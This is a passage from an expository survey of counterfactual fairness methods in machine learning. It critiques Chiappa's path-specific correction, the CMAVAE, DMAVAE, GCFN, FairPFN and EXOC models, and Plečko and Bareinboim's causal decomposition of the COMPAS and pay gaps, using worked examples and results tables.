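given the applicant's features, where a is the actual sex and a′ the baseline. As a woman, the same person would have had M = 1, L = 2 and a prediction of 5. The remaining difference of 2 is the effect of sex on strength, which the firm accepts.

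Chiappa compares this method with the two earlier ones. In a linear model, Kilbertus and colleagues' constraint for a proxy cancels M from the prediction, leaving 2L − 2M in this example. Nabi and Shpitser's method replaces M and L with averages. The table gives the results for this applicant and for an average man, whose U<sub>M</sub> and U<sub>L</sub> are zero.

| Method | This applicant | Average man |
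|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 16 | 11 |
| Sex set to female on every path | 5 | 0 |
| Experience treated as a proxy (Kilbertus and colleagues) | 4 | 2 |
| Experience and strength averaged (Nabi and Shpitser) | 2 | 2 |
| Unfair paths corrected (Chiappa) | 7 | 2 |

All three path-specific methods give the same result for the average man, but only Chiappa's fully counts how much more experienced and stronger this applicant is than other men.

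For non-linear relationships, Chiappa uses a VAE with a latent variable for each feature that needs correcting. Its encoder, like that of the Fair Causal VAE, uses the features and A but not the outcome. The decoder recomputes the features and predicts the outcome, and the final prediction is an average over 500 samples of the latent variables.

The method can fail if the model is wrong. For example, if sex affects experience in a way the model cannot represent, part of the effect ends up in U<sub>M</sub>, and the correction doesn't remove it. Chiappa adds a maximum mean discrepancy penalty to make the latent variables independent of A. As with the hospital model, this can repair a poor fit but can't show that each person's U is correct.

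### Tests of the method

Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data so that admissions favoured men, and tried to remove the direct effect of sex. Predictions were 71.6% accurate using sex and department, and 67.9% accurate using department alone. Their method was 67.1% accurate, close to the accuracy from department alone. A fair model should lose accuracy here because the admissions it predicts are biased.

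In the Adult census data, Chiappa treated the direct effect of sex on income and all effects through marital status as unfair, but allowed effects through education, occupation and working hours. Uncorrected predictions were 82.7% accurate. Corrected predictions were 81.2% accurate without the independence penalty and 73.4% accurate with the strongest penalty. Chiappa considers about 78% a fair accuracy because the latent variables had similar distributions for men and women at that penalty strength.

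Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.8% accurate on the same data when the constraint had almost no effect, and 73.4% accurate with a strict constraint. This supports Chiappa's criticism that averaging over the features causes most of the loss. But about 76% of people in Adult have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate than Nabi and Shpitser's method and only slightly less accurate than Chiappa's, which reached 78%.

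On the German Credit data, Chiappa treated the direct effect of sex as unfair, along with its effects through savings, housing and the state of the applicant's current account. Accuracy stayed at 76.0% for every strength of the penalty, the same as without any correction. The test set had only 300 people, so a small loss of accuracy might not show. None of these experiments can check whether an individual's corrected prediction is right, because nobody knows what that person's features would have been in the counterfactual case.

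### A hidden cause of department and admission

All these methods need to separate the effect of the department from the effects of whatever led people to apply there. Suppose half the men and half the women who apply to a university are well prepared. Men apply to a demanding department only if they are well prepared, while women apply to it whether or not they are well prepared. The department ignores sex and admits 60% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the others. It then admits 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

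Preparation U is a latent confounder of department choice and admission. Sex and preparation are independent among all applicants but not among applicants to the same department. Comparing men and women who applied to the same department therefore doesn't isolate discrimination. At Berkeley, department 1 may have favoured women, or the 108 women who applied may have been unusually well prepared. If they were much better prepared than the men, they could have faced discrimination even with an admission rate of 82%.

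Nabi and Shpitser point out that the observed data don't determine the direct effect in this situation. They suggest measuring the hidden variable or good proxies for it. Otherwise, one can calculate bounds on the direct effect, or constrain a larger effect that the data do determine, provided that all the paths it includes have effects in the same direction. They call an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the causal model until the effect can be calculated "redefining success", and reject it because fairness in the altered model is little evidence of fairness in the real world.

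### Inferring confounders of the mediator

Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, try to infer the hidden variable from proxies. Their model, CMAVAE, extends CEVAE to mediators. A single latent variable U affects the attribute, the mediator, the outcome and the proxies X:

$$p(u,x,a,m,y)=p(u)\,p(x\mid u)\,p(a\mid u)\,p(m\mid u,a)\,p(y\mid u,a,m)$$

As with CEVAE, the estimated effects are correct if the model recovers this joint distribution.

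Cheng and colleagues tested CMAVAE on simulations based on data from 899 unemployed people in a job-training trial. The trial's mediator was confidence in looking for work, and its outcome was depressive symptoms. In one setting with 500 people, CMAVAE's error for the direct effect was 0.1%, against 0.8% to 2.5% for five standard methods. However, every true effect in this simulation was zero, which favours a model that underestimates effects. CMAVAE also did better in a separate simulation with nonzero effects, in which one hidden variable influenced everything, as the model assumes.

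In *Disentangled Representation for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that one latent variable is too few. Demand in the job market may affect both which subject people choose and how many places a department has, but it does not affect anyone's sex. Their model, DMAVAE, has three latent variables: U<sub>AM</sub> for confounders of the attribute and mediator, U<sub>AY</sub> for confounders of the attribute and outcome, and U<sub>MY</sub> for confounders of the mediator and outcome. Separate encoders infer them from the proxies.

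| Average error with 10,000 simulated people | CMAVAE | DMAVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Three confounders: direct effect | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Three confounders: indirect effect | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| Three confounders: total effect | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| One shared confounder: direct effect | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| One shared confounder: indirect effect | 3.8% | 4.7% |

DMAVAE divides the total effect into its parts better than CMAVAE when there are three separate confounders, and about as well when there is only one. This division matters more than the total if the aim is to judge the direct path alone.

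Both teams applied their models to the Adult dataset, with sex as the attribute, occupation as the mediator and income as the outcome. Cheng and colleagues found that only a small part of the effect of sex went through occupation. Xu and colleagues estimated a direct effect of 0.804 and an indirect effect of 0.002, and concluded that direct discrimination was significant but that there was almost none through occupation.

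The direct effect is implausibly large. By their definition, it means being male raises the chance of a high income by 80 percentage points. Men make up two-thirds of the data, and about 30% of them have high incomes. If everyone were male, at most about 53% of people would have high incomes, even assuming that every woman would have one as a man. An 80-point effect is hard to reconcile with that limit, unless the figure is on another scale.

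The choice of proxies is also a problem. Both models use all the remaining features, including marital status and working hours, as proxies for hidden confounders, and neither has an arrow from sex to these features. If sex does affect working hours, the inferred U contains some of that effect, and adjusting for U removes that part from the estimates. Occupation may then seem to matter little because the model treats other mediators as confounders.

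### Can sex or race be a cause?

Every graph in this debate has arrows leading out of A, which tre"A" as a cause. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland argued that an attribute such as sex or race cannot be a cause, because a cause must be something that could have been different for the same person, like a medical treatment. This view is often summarized as "no causation without manipulation". Pearl's framework requires only that we can replace the equation for A, even if nobody could change A in practice.

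In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to this step. Replacing the equation for sex makes sense only if sex is separate from the features it supposedly affects, and they argue that these features are part of what makes up the social category. Having three sides is part of being a triangle, not an effect of it. Similarly, if being a woman in 1973 partly consisted in facing certain expectations about what to study, those expectations were not an effect of being a woman. On this view, sex is not an isolated attribute A that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. Calling department choice a mediator therefore already assumes a disputed view of what sex is.

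One reply is to change something more definite than sex or race. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that interventions on such attributes are hard to conceive of and impossible to randomise, and recommend intervening on proxies such as names. Nabi and Shpitser cite experiments in which researchers sent employers CVs that were identical except for the name, which sounded either white or African American. These experiments test the direct path from an employer's belief about an applicant's race to the decision, without requiring anyone's race to change. However, a name may also suggest social class.

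Another reply is to intervene on the mediator. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) interpret some estimated effects of race as the inequality that would remain if a mediator, such as income, had the same distribution in each group. The calculation that Berkeley would have admitted 51.6% of women if they had applied to the same departments as men can be read this way, because it changes where women apply but not their sex.

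These replies give a meaning to the direct path and to averages across groups. But full counterfactual fairness also depends on where a particular woman would have applied as a man, which the replies don't establish. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there is no fact about where she would have applied, so the prediction of 51% for the woman who applied to department 4 doesn't estimate any real quantity.

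## Networks trained on counterfactual features

Chiappa's method corrects each applicant's mediators before every prediction. A network can instead use the recorded mediators if it is trained to make the same prediction from a person's actual mediators as from those the person would have had in another group. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) train the Generative Counterfactual Fairness Network (GCFN) this way in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, to avoid inferring a latent variable that a VAE's fit to the data does not determine.

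### Generating the missing mediators

Ma and colleagues sort the features into mediators M, which the attribute A may affect, and covariates X, which it does not. They then train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator G takes a person's x, a and m and returns two versions of the mediators, one for each value of A. The discriminator D sees the covariates and both versions, with the real mediators replacing the generator's copy of them. It guesses which version is real, and so which group the person belongs to. The two networks solve

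$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(X,\tilde M)_A\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M-G(X,A,M)_A\rVert^2\big]$$

where M̃ is the pair of versions and D(X, M̃)<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct answer. The second term makes the generator reproduce the real mediators when it is given the person's actual group.

The predictor h then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}(h)+\lambda\,\max_{j}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(X,M)-h(X,\hat M_j)\rVert^2\big]$$

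The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for predicting Y. In the second term, M̂<sub>j</sub> is the counterfactual version of M generated by the j-th of ten separately trained GANs, and the penalty uses whichever GAN makes the predictor look most unfair. After training, the predictor needs only X and M.

### What the guarantee covers

If h changes by at most C for each unit of change in the mediators, its true unfairness has the bound

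$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(X,M)-h(X,M_{A'})\rVert^2\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h(X,M)-h(X,\hat M)\rVert^2+2C^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat M-M_{A'}\rVert^2$$

where M<sub>A′</sub> stands for the true counterfactual mediators. (The paper prints C in place of 2C² and omits the other factor of 2, but the inequality can fail without them.) A small penalty therefore guarantees fairness only if the generated mediators are close to the true ones.

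Ma and colleagues prove that they can be, under these conditions:

- Among people with the same X, the mediators a person would have in each group are independent of the person's actual group.
- There is one mediator, and it is continuous.
- The mediator always rises, or always falls, with a single background variable U.

The counterfactual mediator then has only two possible values,

$$m'=F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(m)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad m'=F_{a'}^{-1}\big(1-F_a(m)\big)$$

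where F<sub>a</sub>(m) is the person's rank, the share of people in group a with the same X whose mediator is at most m. The person either keeps this rank in the other group or has it reversed. The latent variable has become a rank. In Silva's credit score example these are the cases ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, and the third condition rules out everything in between by assumption.

Each GAN reaches one of the two solutions, depending on its starting weights. Taking the worst of ten is meant to cover both, but all ten may reach the same one. If they do reach both, a fully fair predictor must give a woman at the 90th percentile the same prediction as a man at the 90th percentile and a man at the 10th, so it loses the information that distinguishes high-ranking men from low-ranking ones.

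With several mediators there are infinitely many solutions, such as the swap of frailty and anxiety in the hospital example, and ten GANs cannot cover them all. Ma and colleagues use the method on the Adult dataset with five mediators, including occupation and marital status, which aren't continuous, so the proof does not apply there.

Leaving A out of the predictor can also prevent it from being both fair and exact. Ma and colleagues reason that A "could only make the predictive model unfairer", but the red-car insurer needed race to set a fair price. A driver in group 1 with X = 3 would have had X = 1 in group 0, so a fair price based on X alone must be the same at 3 and 1. Another driver in group 1 has X = 1 and would have had X = −1, so the price must also be the same at 1 and −1. Yet in group 1, X values of 3, 1 and −1 correspond to aggression of 1, −1 and −3. To be fair to everyone,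 a price based on X alone must be constant or repeat every two units. A price based on U, or on X and A together, could be both fair and exact.

### Results against the VAE methods

Measuring counterfactual fairness requires true counterfactuals, so Ma and colleagues simulated data, including two versions of the law school data with 101,570 applicants each. Sex was the sensitive attribute, and GPA and LSAT scores were the mediators. They scored each method by its accuracy minus γ times its unfairness, with γ between 0.1 and 1. GCFN scored highest, beating baselines that included mCEVAE, DCEVAE and the adversarial VAE of Grari and colleagues by up to about 30%. The counterfactual mediators it generated were also close to the true ones. Their squared error was 5% and 8% of the squared distance between actual and counterfactual mediators in the law school simulations, and 14% in a fully synthetic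 dataset.

Low noise in the mediators makes these simulations easier. Its standard deviation is at most 0.1 before scaling, so A and the covariates almost determine the mediators. The two candidate counterfactuals therefore nearly coincide, differing on average by at most twice the mediator's standard deviation. The mediators also add little information about a person beyond A and the covariates, so a predictor using only the covariates would be fair and probably about as accurate as the best fair predictor. The results therefore hardly test whether GCFN can keep useful information from mediators.

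Ma and colleagues compared GCFN with the COMPAS risk score on records of criminal defendants. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell from 42.0% with COMPAS to 35.2% with GCFN, while the false negative rate rose from 26.9% to 30.3%. Raising the threshold for "high risk" would also lower the first rate and raise the second. One can't tell how much the penalty contributed without results for the same network trained without it.

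### Averaging features or predictions

Averaging across counterfactuals can rule out unfairness by construction, whereas a penalty only discourages it. In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) infer U, generate the person's features in every other group, and combine the actual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, such as the mean, whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. The predictor receives the result along with U. Zhou and colleagues instead average the predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

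The city's crime example shows both. One person has X = 3 and a prediction of 6 in group 1, and X = 1 and a prediction of 4 in group 0. Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of the population:

- Averaged feature: (3 + 1)/2 = 2, whichever group the person belongs to.
- Averaged prediction: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, whichever group the person belongs to.

Each weight has to stay attached to its group, because applying a weight of 0.8 to each person's actual record would give 5.6 in group 1 but 4.4 in group 0.

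Zuo, Khalili and Zhang present their method as a way to use all the features, including descendants of A, but its averaged features contain no information beyond U if A and U determine the features. In that case, U alone determines the set of a person's features across all groups, and so any symmetric function of that set, including the average. The same is true of Zhou and colleagues' average. When A and U are independent, it equals the expected outcome given U, which is the best prediction that Kusner and colleagues' original method could make. The model that generates the counterfactual features still uses the latent variable.

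Averaging can still make learning easier. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* fits linear predictors to synthetic data with a non-linear relationship. The mean squared error was 1.11 when the input was U and 0.83 with either averaged features or averaged predictions. Averaging added no information, so the improvement came from giving the linear model the same information in a more convenient form.

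Zuo, Khalili and Zhang prove that their predictor is perfectly fair if the causal model is known. In their experiments, they had to learn the model from data with a VAE. The table shows results with DCEVAE as the causal model and sex as the attribute. "Change" is the average change in a person's prediction when sex changes.

| Predictor | Adult: accuracy | Adult: change | Law school: mean squared error | Law school: change |
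|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 0.229 | 0.868 | 0.134 |
| Penalty on the difference between predictions | 79.1% | 0.082 | 0.870 | 0.099 |
| Averaged features and U | 79.3% | 0.016 | 0.869 | 0.108 |
| U and non-descendants only | 78.6% | 0 | 0.878 | 0 |

On the law school data, a method with a proof of perfect fairness removed only a fifth of the unfairness, probably because the VAE reconstructs a person's features imperfectly. The average then includes details of the actual features that U doesn't capture, which would explain both the better accuracy and the remaining unfairness.

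Zhou and colleagues address the problem that inaccurate counterfactual features may look unlike any real person's, so a predictor trained only on real records can do badly on them. They add the generated records to the training data and label each with the person's actual outcome. On simulated law school data, this gave a better trade-off between error and fairness than predicting from U or from averaged features. They also prove that for classification, even with perfect counterfactuals, requiring fairness raises the cross-entropy loss by the amount of information A carries about Y once U is known.

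### Adding a cause of the attribute

*Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that using latent knowledge alone leaves out information about where the sensitive attribute comes from. Its framework, EXOC, adds two latent variables to the law school model. The auxiliary variable U<sub>1</sub> is a common cause of A and Y and replaces the direct arrow from A to Y. The control variable U<sub>2</sub> is a descendant of Y. Training adds γ times the squared distance between U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> to the usual variational loss, and a larger γ gives fairness more weight relative to accuracy. A regression on latent knowledge then makes the predictions.

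On Adult, with race as the attribute, EXOC was somewhat more accurate than the original latent-knowledge method and about as fair. Its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 72.7% for latent knowledge and 72.4% for giving everyone the same prediction. The distance between the distributions of predictions under different races was 1.58 for EXOC, 1.62 for latent knowledge and 6.99 for a model using all the features. The difference in distance between EXOC and latent knowledge was well within the variation between runs. On the law school data, the two methods' errors were almost equal (0.902 for EXOC and 0.904 for latent knowledge).

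The theoretical argument for EXOC is weaker. Changing A cannot affect U<sub>1</sub>, because U<sub>1</sub> causes A. Redrawing the arrow therefore reclassifies a direct effect of race as a spurious association, which counterfactual fairness permits. If race does affect the outcome directly, the new graph is wrong, and Nabi and Shpitser's objection to deleting arrows applies.

Tian and colleagues also compare upper limits on how much the outcome can change in a linear model with and without U<sub>1</sub>. They conclude that adding U<sub>1</sub> lowers the limit, reasoning that the effect of A matters more than random variation. But adding U<sub>1</sub> can also raise the limit. If every coefficient and standard deviation is 1 and A changes by 1, their formulas give 5.2 without U<sub>1</sub> and 6 with it. The calculation also draws a new value of latent knowledge for the counterfactual, so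 it doesn't compare the same person in two situations.

### A pretrained model that needs no graph

*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) aims to work without a causal graph from the user. It builds on TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables. Given a new table, TabPFN uses the labelled rows to predict labels for the unlabelled rows in a single pass, with no further training.

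FairPFN is a transformer trained on data from about 1.5 million random causal models. Each causal model generates a biased table, in which a binary attribute A affects other variables. It then generates the outcomes again with the same noise but with all arrows out of A removed. The transformer learns to predict these fair outcomes from the biased table. To apply it to a real table, the user only has to specify which column is A.

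In effect, the network averages over possible causal models φ:

$$p(y_{\mathrm{fair}}\mid x,D)\propto\int p(y_{\mathrm{fair}}\mid x,\varphi)\,p(D\mid\varphi)\,p(\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

Here D is the table and p(φ) is how often a model like φ occurred in pretraining. If two causal models explain the table equally well but imply different counterfactuals, more data won't distinguish them, and the one that occurred more often in pretraining gets more weight. Robertson and colleagues built the causal assumptions into the synthetic data, so the user no longer supplies them. The latent variables are also in the synthetic data, as the noise that stays the same when the arrows are removed.

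Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 synthetic datasets with six kinds of causal structure. On 40% of the datasets, no competitor was better on accuracy or fairness without being worse on the other, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. Most of the large failures came from datasets with fewer than 250 rows. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of A on predictions was below 0.01. The largest change for any individual, measured with counterfactuals from assumed graphs, was below 0.05 on the law school data and below 0.2 on Adult. On the law school data, FairPFN's predictions correlated with the unexplained parts of GPA and LSAT scores about as strongly as the predictions of a model trained on these residuals. This suggests that the network recovers something like the error terms of Kusner and colleagues' level 3.

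In every causal model used to pretrain FairPFN, the protected attribute A has no causes. When Robertson and colleagues broke this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. FairPFN also removes only the effect of the attribute designated as protected. With race as A in the law school data, its predictions correlated more strongly with sex than an ordinary model's did.

Pretraining on causal models does not reliably make a network's predictions fair unless the network is also trained to predict fair outcomes. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) found that TabPFN and its fine-tuned variants predicted more accurately than the baselines but improved fairness only moderately and inconsistently.

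### Prediction sets

A school may want a range of plausible grades for each applicant instead of one number. Conformal prediction can produce such ranges from any predictor f. It computes the error |f(x, a) − y| for people with known outcomes, finds the threshold that 90% of these errors fall below, and includes every y within that threshold of a new person's prediction. The ranges contain the true outcome about 90% of the time, but a person's range can shift if their group changes.

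*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* replaces the error with its average over the person's actual and counterfactual records, then sets the threshold as before. For the person whose predictions are 6 and 4, a threshold of 1.5 gives the range from 3.5 to 6.5 in both groups. The table shows results for the law school data, with race as the attribute. Disparity is 0 if the actual and counterfactual ranges are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

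| Method | Coverage | Average width | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranges | 89.8% | 2.85 | 0.405 |
| Union of the two ranges | 94.4% | 3.57 | 0 |
| Averaged errors | 90.0% | 3.11 | 0 |
| Ranges around Zhou and colleagues' predictions | 89.7% | 2.96 | 0 |

Averaging the errors leaves the original predictor unchanged, so its point predictions stay more accurate than Zhou and colleagues' but also stay unfair. The range is fair, but the point predictions still change by 0.72 on average when race changes.

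The coverage and fairness guarantees need different assumptions. Coverage requires only that new applicants resemble those used to set the threshold, so it holds even if every counterfactual is wrong. Fairness requires correct counterfactuals, and its proof also assumes that A and U are independent and that A and X determine U. When the researchers added noise to the background variables, disparity rose from 0 to 0.03 on the law school data and to 0.12 on synthetic data, compared with 0.41 and 0.71 for ordinary ranges. Random noise is a mild test, though, because a wrong causal model would shift many people's counterfactuals in the same direction.

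### What stays fixed when A changes

All these methods need a rule for what stays the same about a person when A changes. In the driver example, the regression 3X − 6A predicts 3 for a driver in group 1 with X = 3. We assume that U has a symmetric distribution.

| What stays fixed | Record in group 0 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded features | X = 3 | 9 |
| Rank within the group | X = 1 | 3 |
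| Rank, but reversed | X = −1 | −3 |

The same regression is fair under one rule and unfair under the other two. If U is aggression, the second row is right, but the values of A and X are not enough to establish that U is aggression.

Recent papers use the same name for their goal but apply different rules. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses the rule in the first row, defining an insurance price as fair if two customers who differed only in the sensitive feature would both get it. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) rejects changing A alone and compares each loan applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances. This avoids implausible records but holds fixed any effect of A on those finances. The paper explicitly does not claim that its matches are causal counterfactuals.

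*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses several rules to generate counterfactuals. One changes only A, another has a language model change just the features that A could plausibly affect, and a third estimates a causal graph from the data. The paper treats an unchanged prediction as perfect counterfactual fairness, but whether a predictor passes can depend on which set of counterfactuals is used.

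An auditor who can't defend any single rule can calculate bounds instead. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) derives them for categorical data from a causal graph, without assuming the form of the equations. Suppose 60% of women and 80% of men have a job, and sex and employment have no common cause. Then between two-thirds and all of the employed women would also have had a job as men. Keeping everyone's rank gives the upper bound and reversing the ranks gives the lower bound, so the two solutions that GCFN allows in its simplest case give the most extreme answers consistent with the data.

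## Recidivism scores: common causes of the attribute and the outcome

In most of the models so far, the sensitive attribute A affects mediators and outcomes, but nothing causes A. Suppose a court uses defendants' birthplaces to predict who will commit another crime. Birthplace can influence a person's race because of historical segregation, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses it as an example of a confounder C of race and a risk score. Since race does not affect birthplace, a score based only on birthplace is counterfactually fair by Kusner and colleagues' lemma, even if almost everyone's race can be predicted from their birthplace.

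### Three parts of a gap

The usual test case is COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Nabi and Shpitser examined. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with two years of follow-up. Plečko and Bareinboim analyse these data with their standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four groups:

- A is race, either white (0) or non-white (1).
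- C contains the confounders, age and sex. Race does not affect them but may be associated with them.
- M contains the mediators: juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge.
- Y is the outcome.

A, C and M can all affect Y, and C can also affect M. A two-headed arrow between A and C represents an association with an unspecified hidden source, so the analyst doesn't have to claim that age causes race or know which historical events linked the two. The model allows no other hidden confounding, such as an unrecorded factor that affects both prior offences and reoffending.

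In the notation of the Berkeley example, the gap between the groups splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=0]
=\;&\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0))-Y(0)\mid A=0] &&\text{(direct)}\\
+\;&\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(1,M(0))\mid A=0] &&\text{(indirect)}\\
+\;&\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid A=0] &&\text{(spurious)}
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect changes the race of white defendants but leaves their criminal records alone. The indirect effect then lets the records change too. The spurious effect compares different people, the non-white defendants and the white ones, with everyone's race set to non-white. Since race no longer varies, any remaining difference must come from what preceded it or was already associated with it, here age and sex. (Plečko and Bareinboim subtract some of these terms. The signs here are arranged so that the parts add up to the gap.)

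If the model's assumptions hold, one can calculate all three parts from the data. The spurious effect, for example, is

$$\sum_c P(y\mid A=1,c)\,\big[P(c\mid A=1)-P(c\mid A=0)\big]$$

Suppose 60% of non-white defendants and 40% of white defendants are young, and that 50% of non-white defendants and 30% of white defendants have long criminal records, whatever their age. The risk of reoffending is 20%, plus 20 percentage points for being young, 30 for a long record and 5 for being non-white. The average risk is then 52% for non-white defendants and 37% for white defendants. Of the 15-point gap, 5 points are direct, 6 are indirect, through criminal record (0.2 × 30), and 4 are spurious, due to age (0.2 × 20).

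The direct and indirect effects average over one group because an average over everyone can hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. But a larger share of the women than of the men are young, so the average among women alone is 3.6 points in favour of men. The full 20-point differences appear only when the effect is calculated separately for each age group.

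### Reoffending, COMPAS scores and pay

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) estimated the three effects of race on actual reoffending, on the COMPAS predictions and on the paper's own adjusted predictor. The table gives these effects in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. Positive numbers mean higher rates for non-white defendants.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Sum |
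|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 8.2 |
| COMPAS predictions | 6.0 ± 3.0 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 17.5 |
| Adjusted predictor | −0.7 ± 1.1 | 0.3 ± 2.0 | 2.8 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |

The gap in the predictions is about twice the gap in reoffending, and two-thirds of the excess is direct. As in Nabi and Shpitser's analysis, this direct effect must run through inputs missing from the data. The spurious effect is about the same for the predictions as for reoffending. (*Causal Fairness Analysis* gives a gap of 9 points for being classified as high-risk, but that figure is much closer to the gap in reoffending.)

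A second decomposition concerns the pay gap among US government employees, where men earned $14,000 a year more than women in 2018 census data. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and job details as mediators. They estimate a direct effect of $9,980 (± $1,049), an indirect effect of $5,126 (± $778) and a spurious effect of −$1,675 (± $955).

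These numbers do not add up to $14,000. The paper's formula subtracts the spurious effect, which gives $16,781. Adding it gives $13,431, which is within the margin of error, so the printed value probably already has the sign of its contribution to the gap. In that case, removing both effects of sex would leave women earning about $1,700 more than men on average.

### What counterfactual fairness permits

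A score based only on age is also counterfactually fair, because counterfactual fairness limits only the effects that A causes, not spurious effects. In the example with the 15-point gap, the score would average 4 points higher for non-white defendants, or 16 points higher if 90% of non-white and 10% of white defendants were young.

Plečko and Bareinboim consider this a serious limitation. They also object that direct and indirect effects can cancel out. In their example, a manager pays men one unit more than women for the same performance, but women perform one unit better. Every woman would have earned the same had she been a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the manager underpays women for their work.

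Kusner and colleagues answer that one should normally protect the causes of A as well, such as the mother's race. They call this ancestral closure. It works for birthplace if the court has recorded it. Once birthplace is protected, a fair score must be the same as it would have been had the defendant been born elsewhere, so the court can no longer use birthplace as a stand-in for race.

Plečko and Bareinboim tested whether race is independent of age and of sex in the COMPAS data, and rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.001). Ancestral closure would add to the protected set whatever hidden factor links race and age, perhaps the history of migration into the county. It wouldn't add age itself, because age doesn't cause race. But age would be a descendant of the protected factor, so a fair score would have to remove that factor's effect on age. The court can't do this without a record of the factor.

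There may be no such factor. If police arrest young non-white people more readily than young white people, race and age will be associated among defendants even if they share no cause, through the kind of selection that Fawkes and colleagues describe. In that case, there is no common cause for ancestral closure to add to the protected attributes.

The requirement can also protect attributes that nobody meant to protect. China's one-child policy mainly affected cities, where it shifted the sex ratio towards boys. If living in a city therefore counts as a cause of a child's sex, a lender that wants to avoid discriminating by sex must also ignore whether an applicant comes from a city. Ancestral closure works well when the cause is recorded and is itself an objectionable basis for a decision, like the mother's race, but it doesn't settle how a risk score should treat age.

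### Business necessity

Another approach is to decide separately whether each path between A and the prediction is acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim base this on business necessity, the legal idea that a good enough reason can justify a practice that affects groups unequally. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* turns the idea into a rule with two parts:

- If a path is not a business necessity, the effect along it on the prediction must be zero.
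- If a path is a business necessity, the effect along it on the prediction must equal the effect along it on the true outcome.

The second part is new. Earlier path-specific methods constrained only the unfair paths, so a predictor could exaggerate a difference it was allowed to use.

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that accepts the spurious effect, through age and sex, but not the direct or indirect effect. COMPAS fails this test because its direct and indirect effects are not zero. The adjusted predictor passes because neither of these effects differs significantly from zero and its spurious effect does not differ significantly from the one for reoffending (p = 0.32). These results do not prove that the predictor meets the court's standard, because the margin of error for the indirect effect is 2 points either way.

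Even if the court had also accepted the indirect effect, COMPAS might still have failed on that path. Its indirect effect is 7.7 points, compared with 5.1 for reoffending, and the two confidence intervals barely overlap. Allowing the score to use criminal records would not justify giving them more weight than their link to reoffending supports.

If no path is a business necessity, all three effects must be zero, which gives the groups the same average prediction. Equal averages can also occur when the effects are nonzero, because effects can cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that in a linear model with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with no gap between groups almost never has all three effects at zero. On the COMPAS data, three standard methods for closing the gap reduced it but did not eliminate the separate effects.

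If every path is a business necessity, the rule leads towards predictive parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of the outcome in every group. A predictor that learns the exact probability of Y from A, C and M satisfies predictive parity. Apart from degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both predictive parity and demographic parity unless A and Y are independent. Choosing which paths to allow means choosing a position between the two. In the COMPAS data, allowing both confounders and mediators gave the largest gap between groups and the smallest violation of predictive parity. Allowing the confounders alone made little difference.

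The rule depends on whether the recorded outcome is a fair standard. If police watch non-white defendants more closely, the indirect effect of 5.1 points partly reflects that extra attention, and a predictor that matches it will reproduce the bias. Matching is easier to defend for outcomes that don't depend on who is being watched.

In US law, business necessity belongs mainly to employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, requires an employer whose practice disproportionately harms a protected group to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but an order cannot repeal a statute. The legal test also differs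 from the causal one, because it depends on whether a practice is justified, and no provision requires an effect to match its size in the true outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim associate direct effects with the other main doctrine, disparate treatment, but disparate treatment generally requires intent, which an estimate of a direct effect cannot establish.

### One confounder allowed, another not

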